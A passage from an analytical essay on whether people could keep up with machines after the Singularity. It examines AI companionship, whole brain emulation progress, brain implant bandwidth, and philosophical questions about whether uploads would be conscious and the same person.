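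Chapman even welcomes the end of hope. Some people fear that if machines satisfied every desire, nobody would have anything to look forward to. He replies that hope makes us undervalue what is happening now, so we may be better off without it. This seems too harsh on hope, since looking forward to a holiday can be one of the best parts of it. But the fear is also exaggerated, because people would still have to wait for future events, such as dinner with friends on Thursday, and could look forward to them.

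Two days later, Borretti (2026) argued in *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* that the friends might not be there. He points out that "hanging out" assumes that other people are around, that they want to see you, and that you want to see them. He expects all three assumptions to fail.

People meet through work, study and asking for help. As a teenager, Borretti had trouble installing the Linux operating system, asked strangers in chatrooms for help, and made friends with some of them. Today he would ask Claude. He still has the friends he made before AI, but he thinks young people will find it much harder to make friends. He also expects that entertainment will keep improving, so people will have less reason to leave the house, and that people who have never needed to learn or struggle will be dull company. Even if you lived for centuries with the friends you have now, you would gradually lose them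 to quarrels, accidents and machines, and be unable to replace them.

Borretti has found a gap in Chapman's description of the village. Villagers traditionally saw a lot of one another because they needed help with harvesting, repairing roofs and looking after babies. If machines do all that, people in an improved village might have excellent houses but rarely see their neighbors.

Borretti's claim that people would be dull is less convincing. The idle rich of earlier centuries didn't have to earn a living, and though some were dull, others held salons that people still write about. But they did need one another for marriages, favours and influence, which partly supports his main point. Children become friends without needing practical help from one another, but usually somebody has first put them in the same classroom.

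A simple model shows how company could disappear even if everyone wanted it. Suppose an evening with a group of friends is worth 10f to each person, where f is the fraction of the group that turns up, and an evening at home with a machine is worth m. People go out if

10f > m.

If an evening at home is worth m = 4 and half the group usually comes, the group evening is worth 5. Those who stayed at home do better by coming, so attendance grows until everyone is there. If machines improve and m rises to 6, a half-full evening is still worth only 5, so people start to stay at home. That makes the next evening worse, and soon nobody comes, even though everyone would have preferred a full group, worth 10, to an evening at home.

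People might need something to bring them together if they no longer needed one another's help. A dinner at the same time every week that people felt they ought to attend could do it, as long as m stayed below 10. Religious services have long worked partly like this. Bostrom's social and cultural ties would help bring people together in person as well as give them a purpose.

If m rose above 10, people would rather be with the machine even when all their friends were waiting for them. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously. He notes that some people are better company than others, and that AI companions might become better still. Most of us feel disgust at the idea, but he wonders whether that reflects our upbringing, and whether a generation that grew up with such companions would think we had hang-ups. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, replies that he cares a lot about whether whoever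 he is talking to is conscious. Bostrom thinks people used to talking to machines might eventually forget to ask.

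## Could people upload themselves or merge with machines?

Several of the futures described so far depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Hanson's ems and the software residents of Tegmark's mixed zones require whole brain emulation, also called uploading. Danaher's cyborg utopia, in its strongest form, requires merging, which means joining a living brain to machines so closely that the two think as one system. Either technology would let humans take part in what happens after the Singularity instead of watching it. Researchers have made real progress towards both, though much less than some headlines suggest.

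### What an emulation has to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew on a workshop in Oxford to set out a roadmap for copying a particular brain into software. It has roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals before its fine structure decays.
2. Scan all of it, finely enough to see the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another.
3. Trace every neuron through the images to get a wiring diagram.
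4. Infer how each cell and synapse behaves.
5. Run the resulting model on a computer.
6. Connect it to a body, real or virtual, so that it has something to sense and do.

An emulation differs from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or report that it had none.

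According to Sandberg and Bostrom, engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole brain works. The engineers would need a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Similarly, someone could copy a radio part by part without knowing why it plays music.

Whole brain emulation is feasible only if it can ignore detail below some level, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in the console's memory but not the individual electrons. Brains may have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the level of synapses or of chemical concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most experts at a workshop chose levels four to six. The fourth includes each neuron's pulses, the fifth adds its electrical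 properties, and the sixth adds concentrations of chemicals. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the necessary level of detail an unresolved question.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The first step may be the closest to being solved. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to researchers who had preserved a whole pig brain so well that electron microscopes showed its synapses largely intact. The procedure is fatal, and scanning destroys the brain because the microscopes need slices only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author used Claude for many of the estimates, puts the resolution of functional MRI at about 100,000 nanometres, while seeing a synapse requires about 15 nanometres.

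Biologists have traced complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. A female fly connectome appeared in October 2024 and a male one in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male one as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. For mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain.

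| | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons in a human brain for each one here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about 6,200 | 290 million |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | over 50 million | 620,000 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | 520,000 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 523 million | 720,000 |
| Human brain, unmapped | about 86 billion | perhaps 170 trillion | 1 |

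Researchers have also scanned about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which is 0.00007 percent of the brain. They identified about 16,000 neurons in it and fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 1.2 zettabytes of data, enough to fill 1.2 billion one-terabyte discs. This assumes one byte for each cube 10 nanometres a side, with 10¹⁵ cubes in a cubic millimetre and 1.2 × 10²¹ in a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Much less would need to be kept afterwards, since the memo puts the useful information at a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less.

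Tracing used to be the worst bottleneck. Experts working on the human sample spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. AI has sped this up considerably. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes a Google tool that can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A human brain would still take about 18 billion hours at that speed, but AI may well take over most of the remaining work.

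Scanning is getting cheaper too. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal width, so that cheaper optical microscopes can see the synapses. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome could cost over $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that researchers could map one in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 for each of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons. At that price a human brain would cost about $123 billion, and human neurons are often larger and harder to trace. The memo gives a more hopeful estimate, that scanning a human brain with optimized equipment might cost around $4 billion. These are guesses about methods that nobody has tried on a whole mouse brain, but they suggest that money and organisation are bigger obstacles to a human wiring map than any law of nature.

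### Why a wiring map doesn't think

A wiring map shows which neurons connect to which, and often how big the connections are. To run it, we also need to know what each neuron does with its inputs. In one of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V across the cell's membrane follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI,

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ measures how slowly charge leaks away, R is the cell's resistance and I is the current arriving from other cells. When V reaches a threshold the neuron fires a pulse, and V drops back. The map tells us which cells contribute to I. It doesn't directly tell us how strongly they do so, whether they push V up or down, or what τ, R and the threshold are.

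These missing numbers can change how an animal behaves, even if the wiring stays the same. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each of which adds 1 unit when active. If the neuron's threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are active, but if its threshold is 0.5, either one is enough. An animal with the first kind of neuron might run away only from things that both look and smell like a predator, while an animal with the second kind might run from anything that looks or smells like one.

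Nobody has faithfully emulated a roundworm, even though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram forty years ago, in 1986. The best model reproduces basic movements but can't learn.

Recording from living brains would supply many of the missing numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had simultaneously recorded the individual pulses of over 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to catch single pulses. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, just over 1 percent of the brain. Their main recommendation is to measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn how to infer function from structure in those animals, and apply the rules to mammals. Expansion microscopy could help because it lets researchers stain particular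 proteins, whereas an electron microscope mostly shows shapes.

Learning is even harder to emulate. A model that keeps the strength of every synapse constant might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form a memory. Real synapses change over hours through chemistry that also depends on sleep, stress and hormones. Researchers can't easily watch this happen, because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue and give only one snapshot. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble a person on a long course of a drug, recognisable but with a changed temperament.

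A brain emulation needs to be more accurate about the rules that all synapses share than about individual synapses. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay about fly emulation, argued that brains are built to tolerate noise, as artificial neural networks do when engineers round off their numbers or delete some of their connections. Another replied that a tiny dose of LSD transforms a person's experience. Both have a point, because the effect of errors depends on whether they are independent. If a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and each has an independent random error of 20 percent, the total is typically off by only 20/√10,000, or 0.2 percent. But if the modeller has misunderstood one type of receptor and every input is 5 percent too strong, the total is 5 percent too strong however many inputs there are.

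Computing power is a smaller problem. According to the website for the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The best chips in the report hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 3,500 to 10,400 of them could hold the model. AI companies already own many more than that. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But they guessed the model's connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, five to ten times too few. The work showed that a computer can run a network of roughly this size, but it revealed very little about anyone's mind.

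### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, the head of a startup called Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Millions of people saw a video of a virtual fly, shown beside a picture of its brain, walking to food, stopping to clean itself, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates sensory neurons to match what the body is touching or tasting, updates the brain model, and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons. The program treats activity in one of the selected neurons as a command to walk forward, in another as a command to turn, and in another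 as a command to clean the antennae. Programs that other researchers had already trained to imitate flies then move the legs.

The ability to walk was therefore already built into the body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model contained none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the brain with three rules (if dusty, clean; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) could produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even random signals sent through such a body could produce movements that look like fly behaviour. Eon admits that the activity in the visual system, the most striking part of the picture, hardly affected what the fly did.

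The brain model has some value despite this criticism, because on its own it had already predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which control grooming. But the video isn't evidence that the model works, because a bad model would have passed the same test. A proper test would examine the activity inside the model. Real flies have a ring of neurons that works like a compass, and an emulation should show the same activity without anyone having programmed it. It should also respond differently when hungry, and an upload of one particular fly should have that fly's memories. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a model reaches level four when it has the full behaviour and learning capacity of its species, and level five when it resembles one individual more than any other. Eon's fly can't learn and performs only a handful of actions, so it reaches neither level. Eon's own post is much more modest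 than the announcement and calls the fly "a first step". Philip Shiu, who developed the brain model, is also an author of the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

The male fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so researchers can now try to make a model fly walk without borrowed programs. Hobbyists used the map for video games first. Within days, one engineer had fed images from *Doom* into simulated visual neurons and used the resulting activity to move and shoot. Another person used a simulated fly brain to control Mario, who ran into walls. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* notes that the developers chose which neurons would press which buttons, so Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, is too generous in saying that these demonstrations validate the map's usefulness.

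The most impressive mammal model has the same weakness. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It may be very useful for studying epilepsy. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the simulation's wiring can't be a copy of any real mouse's. On the available evidence, nobody has yet emulated any animal.

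### What brain implants can read and write

People have already tried a primitive version of merging with machines, which gives it a big advantage over uploading. An electrode beside a neuron picks up a small voltage spike each time the neuron fires. While the person tries to move a hand or say a known sentence, a computer counts the spikes on every electrode many times a second and learns which patterns go with which attempts. It can then use the patterns to infer what the person is trying to do or say.

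Three American teams have used this to restore speech to people who were paralysed or had lost clear speech. Groups at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported their results in 2023, and a group at the University of California, Davis, followed in 2024. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor. To compare speech with cursors, we can assume that a word has five letters and that each letter of English carries about one bit of information, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. Somebody who produces w words a minute then communicates at

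w × 5 / 60 bits per second.

| Trial | Electrodes | People | Result | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 256 | 1 | 62 words a minute, 24% of them wrong | 5, before errors |
| San Francisco | 253 | 1 | 78 words a minute, 25% of them wrong | 6.5, before errors |
| Davis | 256 | 1 | 32 words a minute, 2.5% of them wrong | 2.7 |
| Neuralink's first participant | 1,024 | 1 | Selecting squares with a cursor | 8.0 |

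Neuralink's figure comes from a game in which the player selects squares in a grid. The usual score is

log₂(N − 1) × (right selections − wrong selections) / time,

where N is the number of squares. With 1,225 squares, each right selection is worth a little over ten bits, so a score of 8.0 means about 47 a minute. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant did this although most of its threads had partly pulled out of the participant's brain soon after surgery, and the company had to rewrite its software to make up for the lost signals.

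In January 2026 Neuralink said that 21 people had joined its trials. The participants have severe paralysis, and moving a cursor by thought can let them work or write to friends without help. This is a wonderful use for an implant, but it restores abilities that most people already have.

Sending information into the brain is harder. In 2021 researchers at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain while he controlled a robot arm, and feeling the objects roughly halved the time he took to pick them up. That year a Spanish team used 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex to let her recognise some letters. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve from the ear, have helped over a million people to hear, usually with about twenty electrodes. These devices produce sensations and are still far from being able to transmit thoughts.

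Merge Labs, which Sam Altman helped found, plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, together with molecules that would make the activity of neurons easier to detect. If this worked, it could reach far more of the brain with less surgery. Ultrasound alone detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons by about a second, so the plan depends almost entirely on the molecules. The company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, much of it from OpenAI, and had no device in human trials at the time.

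It is hard to say how good a connection would have to be for a brain and a machine to think as one system. The best comparison may be the link between the two halves of a human brain, which has about 200 million nerve fibres, nearly 200,000 times as many as Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. On that trend, getting from 1,024 to 200 million would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or more than 120 years. A merger might need far fewer connections, though, and AI could speed up the engineering.

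### Does the brain run at ten bits a second?

Musk often says that people need implants because typing and talking are such slow ways to communicate with a computer. But in 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, at the California Institute of Technology, argued that the person is the slow part. They estimated how much information people express in many activities and kept getting about ten bits a second, though the senses take in around a billion. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, which is ten bits a second by the formula above. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so recognising one takes about 65 bits, and champions inspect the cube for about five and a half seconds, which gives twelve bits a second. Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant, since a faster connection wouldn't make him think any faster.

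The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that this leaves out most of what the brain does. Standing up requires constant adjustments to many muscles, and walking through a crowd requires even more, though we aren't aware of making them. An implant might be able to use some of this unconscious activity. Paradromics, one of Neuralink's competitors, reported a rate of over 200 bits a second in sheep, by playing sounds to them and working out from their brain activity what they had heard. The test measured how much information an implant can carry, but not how fast anyone could use one to communicate deliberately.

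Counting bits of output is also a strange way to measure thought. A chess player may think hard for ten minutes before choosing one of thirty possible moves, yet her choice conveys only about five bits, or 0.008 bits a second. An implant that read her reasoning instead of her move would get much more information, but nobody knows how to build one, and she might not want it.

Still, the estimate seems roughly right for how fast people can deliberately tell a machine what they want, which is what matters most to Musk's argument. The best implants are already about as fast as a hand on a mouse, so a better one would help paralysed people far more than anyone else. Faster input has a similar problem. Bostrom has pointed out that our eyes already take in data very quickly, and that the hard part is making sense of it.

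### Could a merged person keep up?

Vinge made a better case for joining people and machines in 1993, because he didn't think it had to involve surgery. He called it intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one should be easier than working out how it works and building another from scratch. Amplification was also already happening, without most people noticing. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

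His proposals included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it, and direct links to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits a second, over ten times what the implants in the table achieve, would be of great use to stroke victims. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but only with an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He suggested that anything more ambitious might require the electrodes to be in place while the brain was forming, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

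Vinge had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but admitted that it wasn't. If only some people could enhance themselves, they would be "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a new mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. This concern deserves attention because people often assume that a future run by enhanced humans would be good for everyone else, yet humans have usually been the main danger to other humans. But we know much more about what people are like at their worst than about a mind that nobody has built yet.

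The more basic objection is that the human partner would soon have nothing to contribute. Chess provided a test of Vinge's suggestion. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, and for a few years such teams seemed stronger than computers alone. As the programs improved, the people had less and less to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game is now a draw.

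Faster machines would make the problem worse. Suppose a merged person takes an hour over a task, with the machine part working for 54 minutes and the brain for 6. If the machine part became a thousand times faster, it would finish in just over 3 seconds, but the brain would still need 6 minutes. A rival without a brain that could do the whole task at machine speed would finish in 3.6 seconds, about a hundred times faster. The merged person could keep up only by leaving almost all of the work to the machine. A better implant wouldn't help, since the delay is in the brain.

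This assumes that machines can do the brain's share as well as the brain does. They can't yet do so for all work, and until they can, a person with good tools can outperform both an unaided person and a machine. Intelligence amplification could therefore be very valuable for a few years, perhaps including the years in which people decide how to handle more powerful systems, but it looks like a poor way to keep up with machines permanently.

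But people might stay in charge without keeping up with machines, as a king can rule through ministers cleverer than he is. Ten bits a second is enough to choose one of 1,024 options every second, which is more than a ruler needs. If a machine reliably did what people wanted, they could direct it by talking to it. If it didn't, connecting it to their brains might be a serious mistake, since an implant that can write to the brain gives the machine a new way to influence what they want.

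Uploads would have a better chance than merged people, because faster computers would speed up all of their thinking, not just the artificial part. They could also copy themselves, as Hanson's ems do. But the first uploads would have no such advantage. The memo estimates that running one emulation at normal human speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 of the chips that AI companies used in 2023. Running it a thousand times faster would take far more, if engineers could do it at all. Engineers could also build an emulation without understanding how the brain works as a whole, so having one wouldn't immediately show them how to make it smarter. They could experiment on copies, but that raises ethical problems.

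### Before superintelligence, or only through it?

Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that AI might overtake brain emulation, and that now looks very likely. Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

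More money would help, and an AI slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would give neuroscientists more time. Pausing AI for decades to let uploading catch up would be much harder, partly because tracing, modelling and chip design all depend on better AI. The computers needed to run emulations could also train AI systems that aren't copies of people.

If superintelligent machines came first, they could solve many of the remaining problems quickly, but not instantly. Chemicals take weeks to soak through a brain, and neurons grown in a laboratory take months to mature. Researchers would also want to test the procedure on mice before destroying a human brain, since a scan that missed something important couldn't be repeated. The memo puts the shortest plausible delay at about six months, and more realistically at over a year. Its author doubts that even a superintelligence would find a way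 to scan a living brain, though he concedes that he hasn't looked very hard. The figure of a year is a guess about inventions that nobody has made, but the argument about physical steps seems sound. It suggests that uploading would come too late to help people through a sudden takeoff.

Uploading would also start with very few people. If a scan cost $4 billion, a million scans would cost more than thirty times what the world produces in a year. Machines could change that if they made the world vastly richer. Until then, most people would still have their biological brains, perhaps with an implant.

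## Would an uploaded or merged person still be human, and the same person?

Suppose engineers learn to copy brains and everyone alive decides to upload. There might then be no humans left for "What will humans do?" to be about, just as if everyone had died. But if the uploads were the same people as before, we could still ask what we will do. Similarly, a teacher who asks her class what they will do as adults is asking about those children, even though they won't be children by then.

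So it matters whether an upload is conscious, whether it is the person who went into the scanner, and whether it is human. More familiar cases show that these are separate issues:

| | Conscious | Same person as you | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your identical twin | Yes | No | Yes |
| You in a dreamless sleep | No | Yes | Yes |
| You, after a witch turns you into a frog | Yes | Yes | No |

### Would an upload be conscious?

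A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. We have no instrument that detects consciousness, and Chalmers thinks that even complete knowledge of how a brain or computer works might leave us unsure whether it is conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. If the biological theorists are right, uploads could hold conversations, run elections and compose symphonies without experiencing any of it.

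Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining a surgeon who replaces a woman's neurons one at a time:

1. A tiny device learns how one neuron responds to its neighbours, then takes its place and responds in the same way.
2. The rest of her brain gets the same signals as before, so she behaves exactly as she would have done anyway. If you ask whether she is conscious, she says yes.
3. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left.
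4. During the process her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or continue.
5. If it vanished suddenly, one replacement would have switched it off. The surgeon could divide that replacement into smaller ones, and in the end a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between full consciousness and none. This seems very unlikely.
6. If it faded, there would be a time when she saw a sunset in dull grey while telling everyone how red it was. She would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about her own experience. This also seems unlikely.
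7. So her consciousness probably continues, and the finished artificial brain is conscious.

If Chalmers's argument works, consciousness depends on how a system is organised. The same is true of being a computer, which is why Chalmers says a simulated computer really is a computer. He agrees with the common objection that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of.

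The sixth step is the easiest to attack because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers could reply that those patients have damaged brains and bump into furniture, while the woman in his example would pass every test. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who notices that she is going blind and tries to say so, but hears her own voice say that she sees perfectly well. It is hard to see what could produce her horrified thoughts if the parts of her brain were still interacting as before. But a biological theorist doesn't have to accept that thoughts depend only on those interactions.

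Another objection concerns the move from artificial neurons to software. Chalmers treats it as unimportant whether each replacement is a chip inside the skull or a process on a distant computer. But according to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on the physical connections inside a system, so chips wired like a brain might be conscious while an ordinary computer running the same emulation would have almost no consciousness. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, suspects that consciousness is closely connected to how living bodies keep themselves alive, which a device that only passed on signals would not reproduce.

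Chalmers also says that we have no more idea how neurons could produce consciousness than how silicon could. That is true, but each of us knows that at least one brain is conscious, and nobody knows this of any chip. His argument makes the biological view harder to defend but doesn't refute it. It also assumes that the replacements are perfect. An emulation that got some of the brain's chemistry wrong might differ in experience as well as behaviour.

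Chalmers expects that if partial uploads became common, most people would soon stop doubting that they were conscious, because few of us could believe that a friend with a half-artificial brain had no conscious experience. He is probably right, but the friend would behave the same way even if the biological view were true, so this widespread belief would not be evidence that the friend was conscious.

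### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. A twin identical to you down to the last molecule would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would be little comfort.

Chalmers argues for pessimism by imagining that a machine scans the brain of a man named Dave without harming it. The next day there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps the house, the job and the friends, while DigiDave is a new person who remembers Dave's life. Now suppose the scanner had destroyed the brain. DigiDave would be exactly the same, so if he wasn't Dave in the first case, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave.

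One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. On this view, Dave is BioDave while BioDave is alive, and DigiDave only if there is no BioDave. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on events that don't affect DigiDave at all. If a technician forgot to switch on the part of the machine that destroys the brain, DigiDave would wake up as a different person from the one he would otherwise have been.

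But Chalmers also has an argument for optimism. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and that Daveₙ is the person after n months. Losing 1 percent of a brain surely doesn't turn one person into another, so

Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ for every n from 0 to 99.

If a = b and b = c, then a = c, so Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. Surgeons could also make the same replacement in a week, an hour or a minute, and it is hard to say at what speed the procedure would start to kill him. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is what a destructive upload does.

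Arguments of this form can fail. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing grain after grain eventually doesn't. Dave may likewise die gradually over the hundred months. Chalmers answers that our brains slowly replace their own matter too, so we might have to conclude that ordinary life is also killing us. He thinks a pessimist does better to argue that the intermediate stages matter. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, it still has the old ship, but if it builds a copy from new planks, it has two ships.

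Chalmers isn't sure who is right. He would happily undergo gradual uploading, which he considers the safest kind, but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to make a copy. Today, the only scans that are detailed enough destroy the brain.

In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a similar case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Chalmers gives the results for 931 of them. The rest in each row were undecided or gave another answer.

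| View of what makes someone the same person | Share who held or leaned towards it | Of these, called the trip survival | Of these, called it death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological continuity | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact, beyond both | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | 100% | 38% | 31% |

In a 2020 survey, just over half of the philosophers asked about uploading called it death, and a little over a quarter called it survival. Someone about to upload could therefore take very little reassurance from expert opinion.

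Chalmers also considers people who die before uploading is possible. A superintelligence might rebuild someone like Einstein from his letters, recordings and genes. But if Einstein had had an identical twin with the same records, the result would fit the twin equally well, and it seems odd to say that it was Einstein just because the machine used his files and not the twin's.

### One brain, two copies

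The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether an upload would be them. Suppose that a scanner destroys your brain and technicians start two emulations from the same file, one in Paris and one in Lima. Both remember your childhood and intend to finish the book you were writing. There seem to be three possibilities:

- You are both of them. But then the one in Paris would be the one in Lima, and they are already thinking different thoughts in different places.
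- You are only one of them. But they started out exactly alike, so nothing could make it one rather than the other.
- You are neither of them. But if the technicians had started only the emulation in Paris, you would have survived, on the psychological view. It is strange to think that you died because something also went well in Lima.

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) makes this argument with a case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies. Parfit chose the case because people have survived with half a brain, and he asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compared someone who saw the operation as death to a man who thought a drug was fatal because it doubled his years of life. The only difference is that, after the operation, the extra years run at the same time.

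Parfit concluded that we should stop asking which of the two people you are. You can't be identical to both, but both can have your memories, character and intentions. You then have the same relation to each of them that you normally have to yourself tomorrow, and this relation is what matters. There may be no answer to whether you are "really" one of them, just as there may be none to whether England was the same nation after 1066.

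The emulation version of the argument assumes that you could survive as a single upload, which someone with a biological theory of identity would deny. The half-brain version avoids this problem because both bodies receive real brain tissue. So Parfit's argument that identity isn't what matters in survival doesn't depend on uploading, but it applies to uploads only if they preserve what does matter.

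He also thought that what matters comes in degrees. People are psychologically connected when there are direct links between them, for example when one remembers what the other did or carries out the other's plans. They are psychologically continuous when a chain of such links joins them, even if no single link stretches the whole way. To use invented figures, if a person loses 5 percent of these links each year, the fraction left after t years is

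0.95ᵗ.

About 60 percent of the direct psychological connections would remain after ten years, 8 percent after fifty and 0.6 percent after a hundred, although the chain of overlapping connections would be unbroken. One of Hanson's fast ems could live through a thousand years while a friend outside lived through one. By then, the em would be continuous with the person who had uploaded but might have hardly any direct connection to that person. Computers could slow the loss by preserving the em's memories, but its plans and character would probably still change.

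Parfit (1987) imagined a scanner that makes a replica of a person but leaves the original alive and fatally ill. The replica tells the original not to worry, because it will look after his children and write his book. On Parfit's view, the original should consider this "about as good as ordinary survival". That view is hard to keep believing when you are the one about to die, and many people would be glad about the children but still terrified.

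The same disagreement affects everyday life among uploads. If an em copies itself for an afternoon's work and then ends the copy, on Parfit's view it has lost an afternoon of memories, much as a patient does after some sedatives. If each copy is a new person, the em has created a person and then killed them.

Chalmers considers it possible that there is nothing more to survival than these physical and psychological connections. In that case, uploading would lack some deeper kind of survival that we imagine we have, but so would going to sleep and waking up. He thinks uploading would then be nearly as good as an ordinary night's sleep.

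### Are you an animal?

The strongest objection to all this is that you are an animal. There is a human animal sitting in your chair, and it has a brain, so presumably it thinks. You are also sitting there and thinking. If you aren't that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is unclear how you could know which one you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this the too-many-thinkers objection. The simplest solution is that you are the animal.

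If people are animals, uploading creates someone new, because a scanner can copy information about an animal but can't move the animal into a computer. The original animal either remains or dies. Even gradual replacement with artificial parts must kill the original person at some stage, because something with no living parts isn't an animal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* associates views of this kind with Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon, and describes these views as still somewhat unpopular but gaining supporters.

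Brain transplants are the main difficulty for Olson's view. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, most people would say that you had gone with it. Olson has to say that the animal stayed behind and somebody else received an organ, as patients now receive livers. This is consistent, but most people would care which of the two woke up in pain.

Someone could also accept that people are animals and agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters. Uploading would then be the end of you, but it might still give you most of what you wanted from going on living. I think the biological view of consciousness is therefore a stronger objection to uploading than the biological view of identity. An upload that isn't you might still enjoy finishing your book, but only if it is conscious.

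### Could one person live for ten thousand years?

Even if uploading preserves a person at first, she may not remain the same person, or a person at all. Vinge saw this dilemma even in the best future he could imagine. He thought a mind that never grew would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. But if it kept growing, he wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could have when it looked back on the mind it had originally been.

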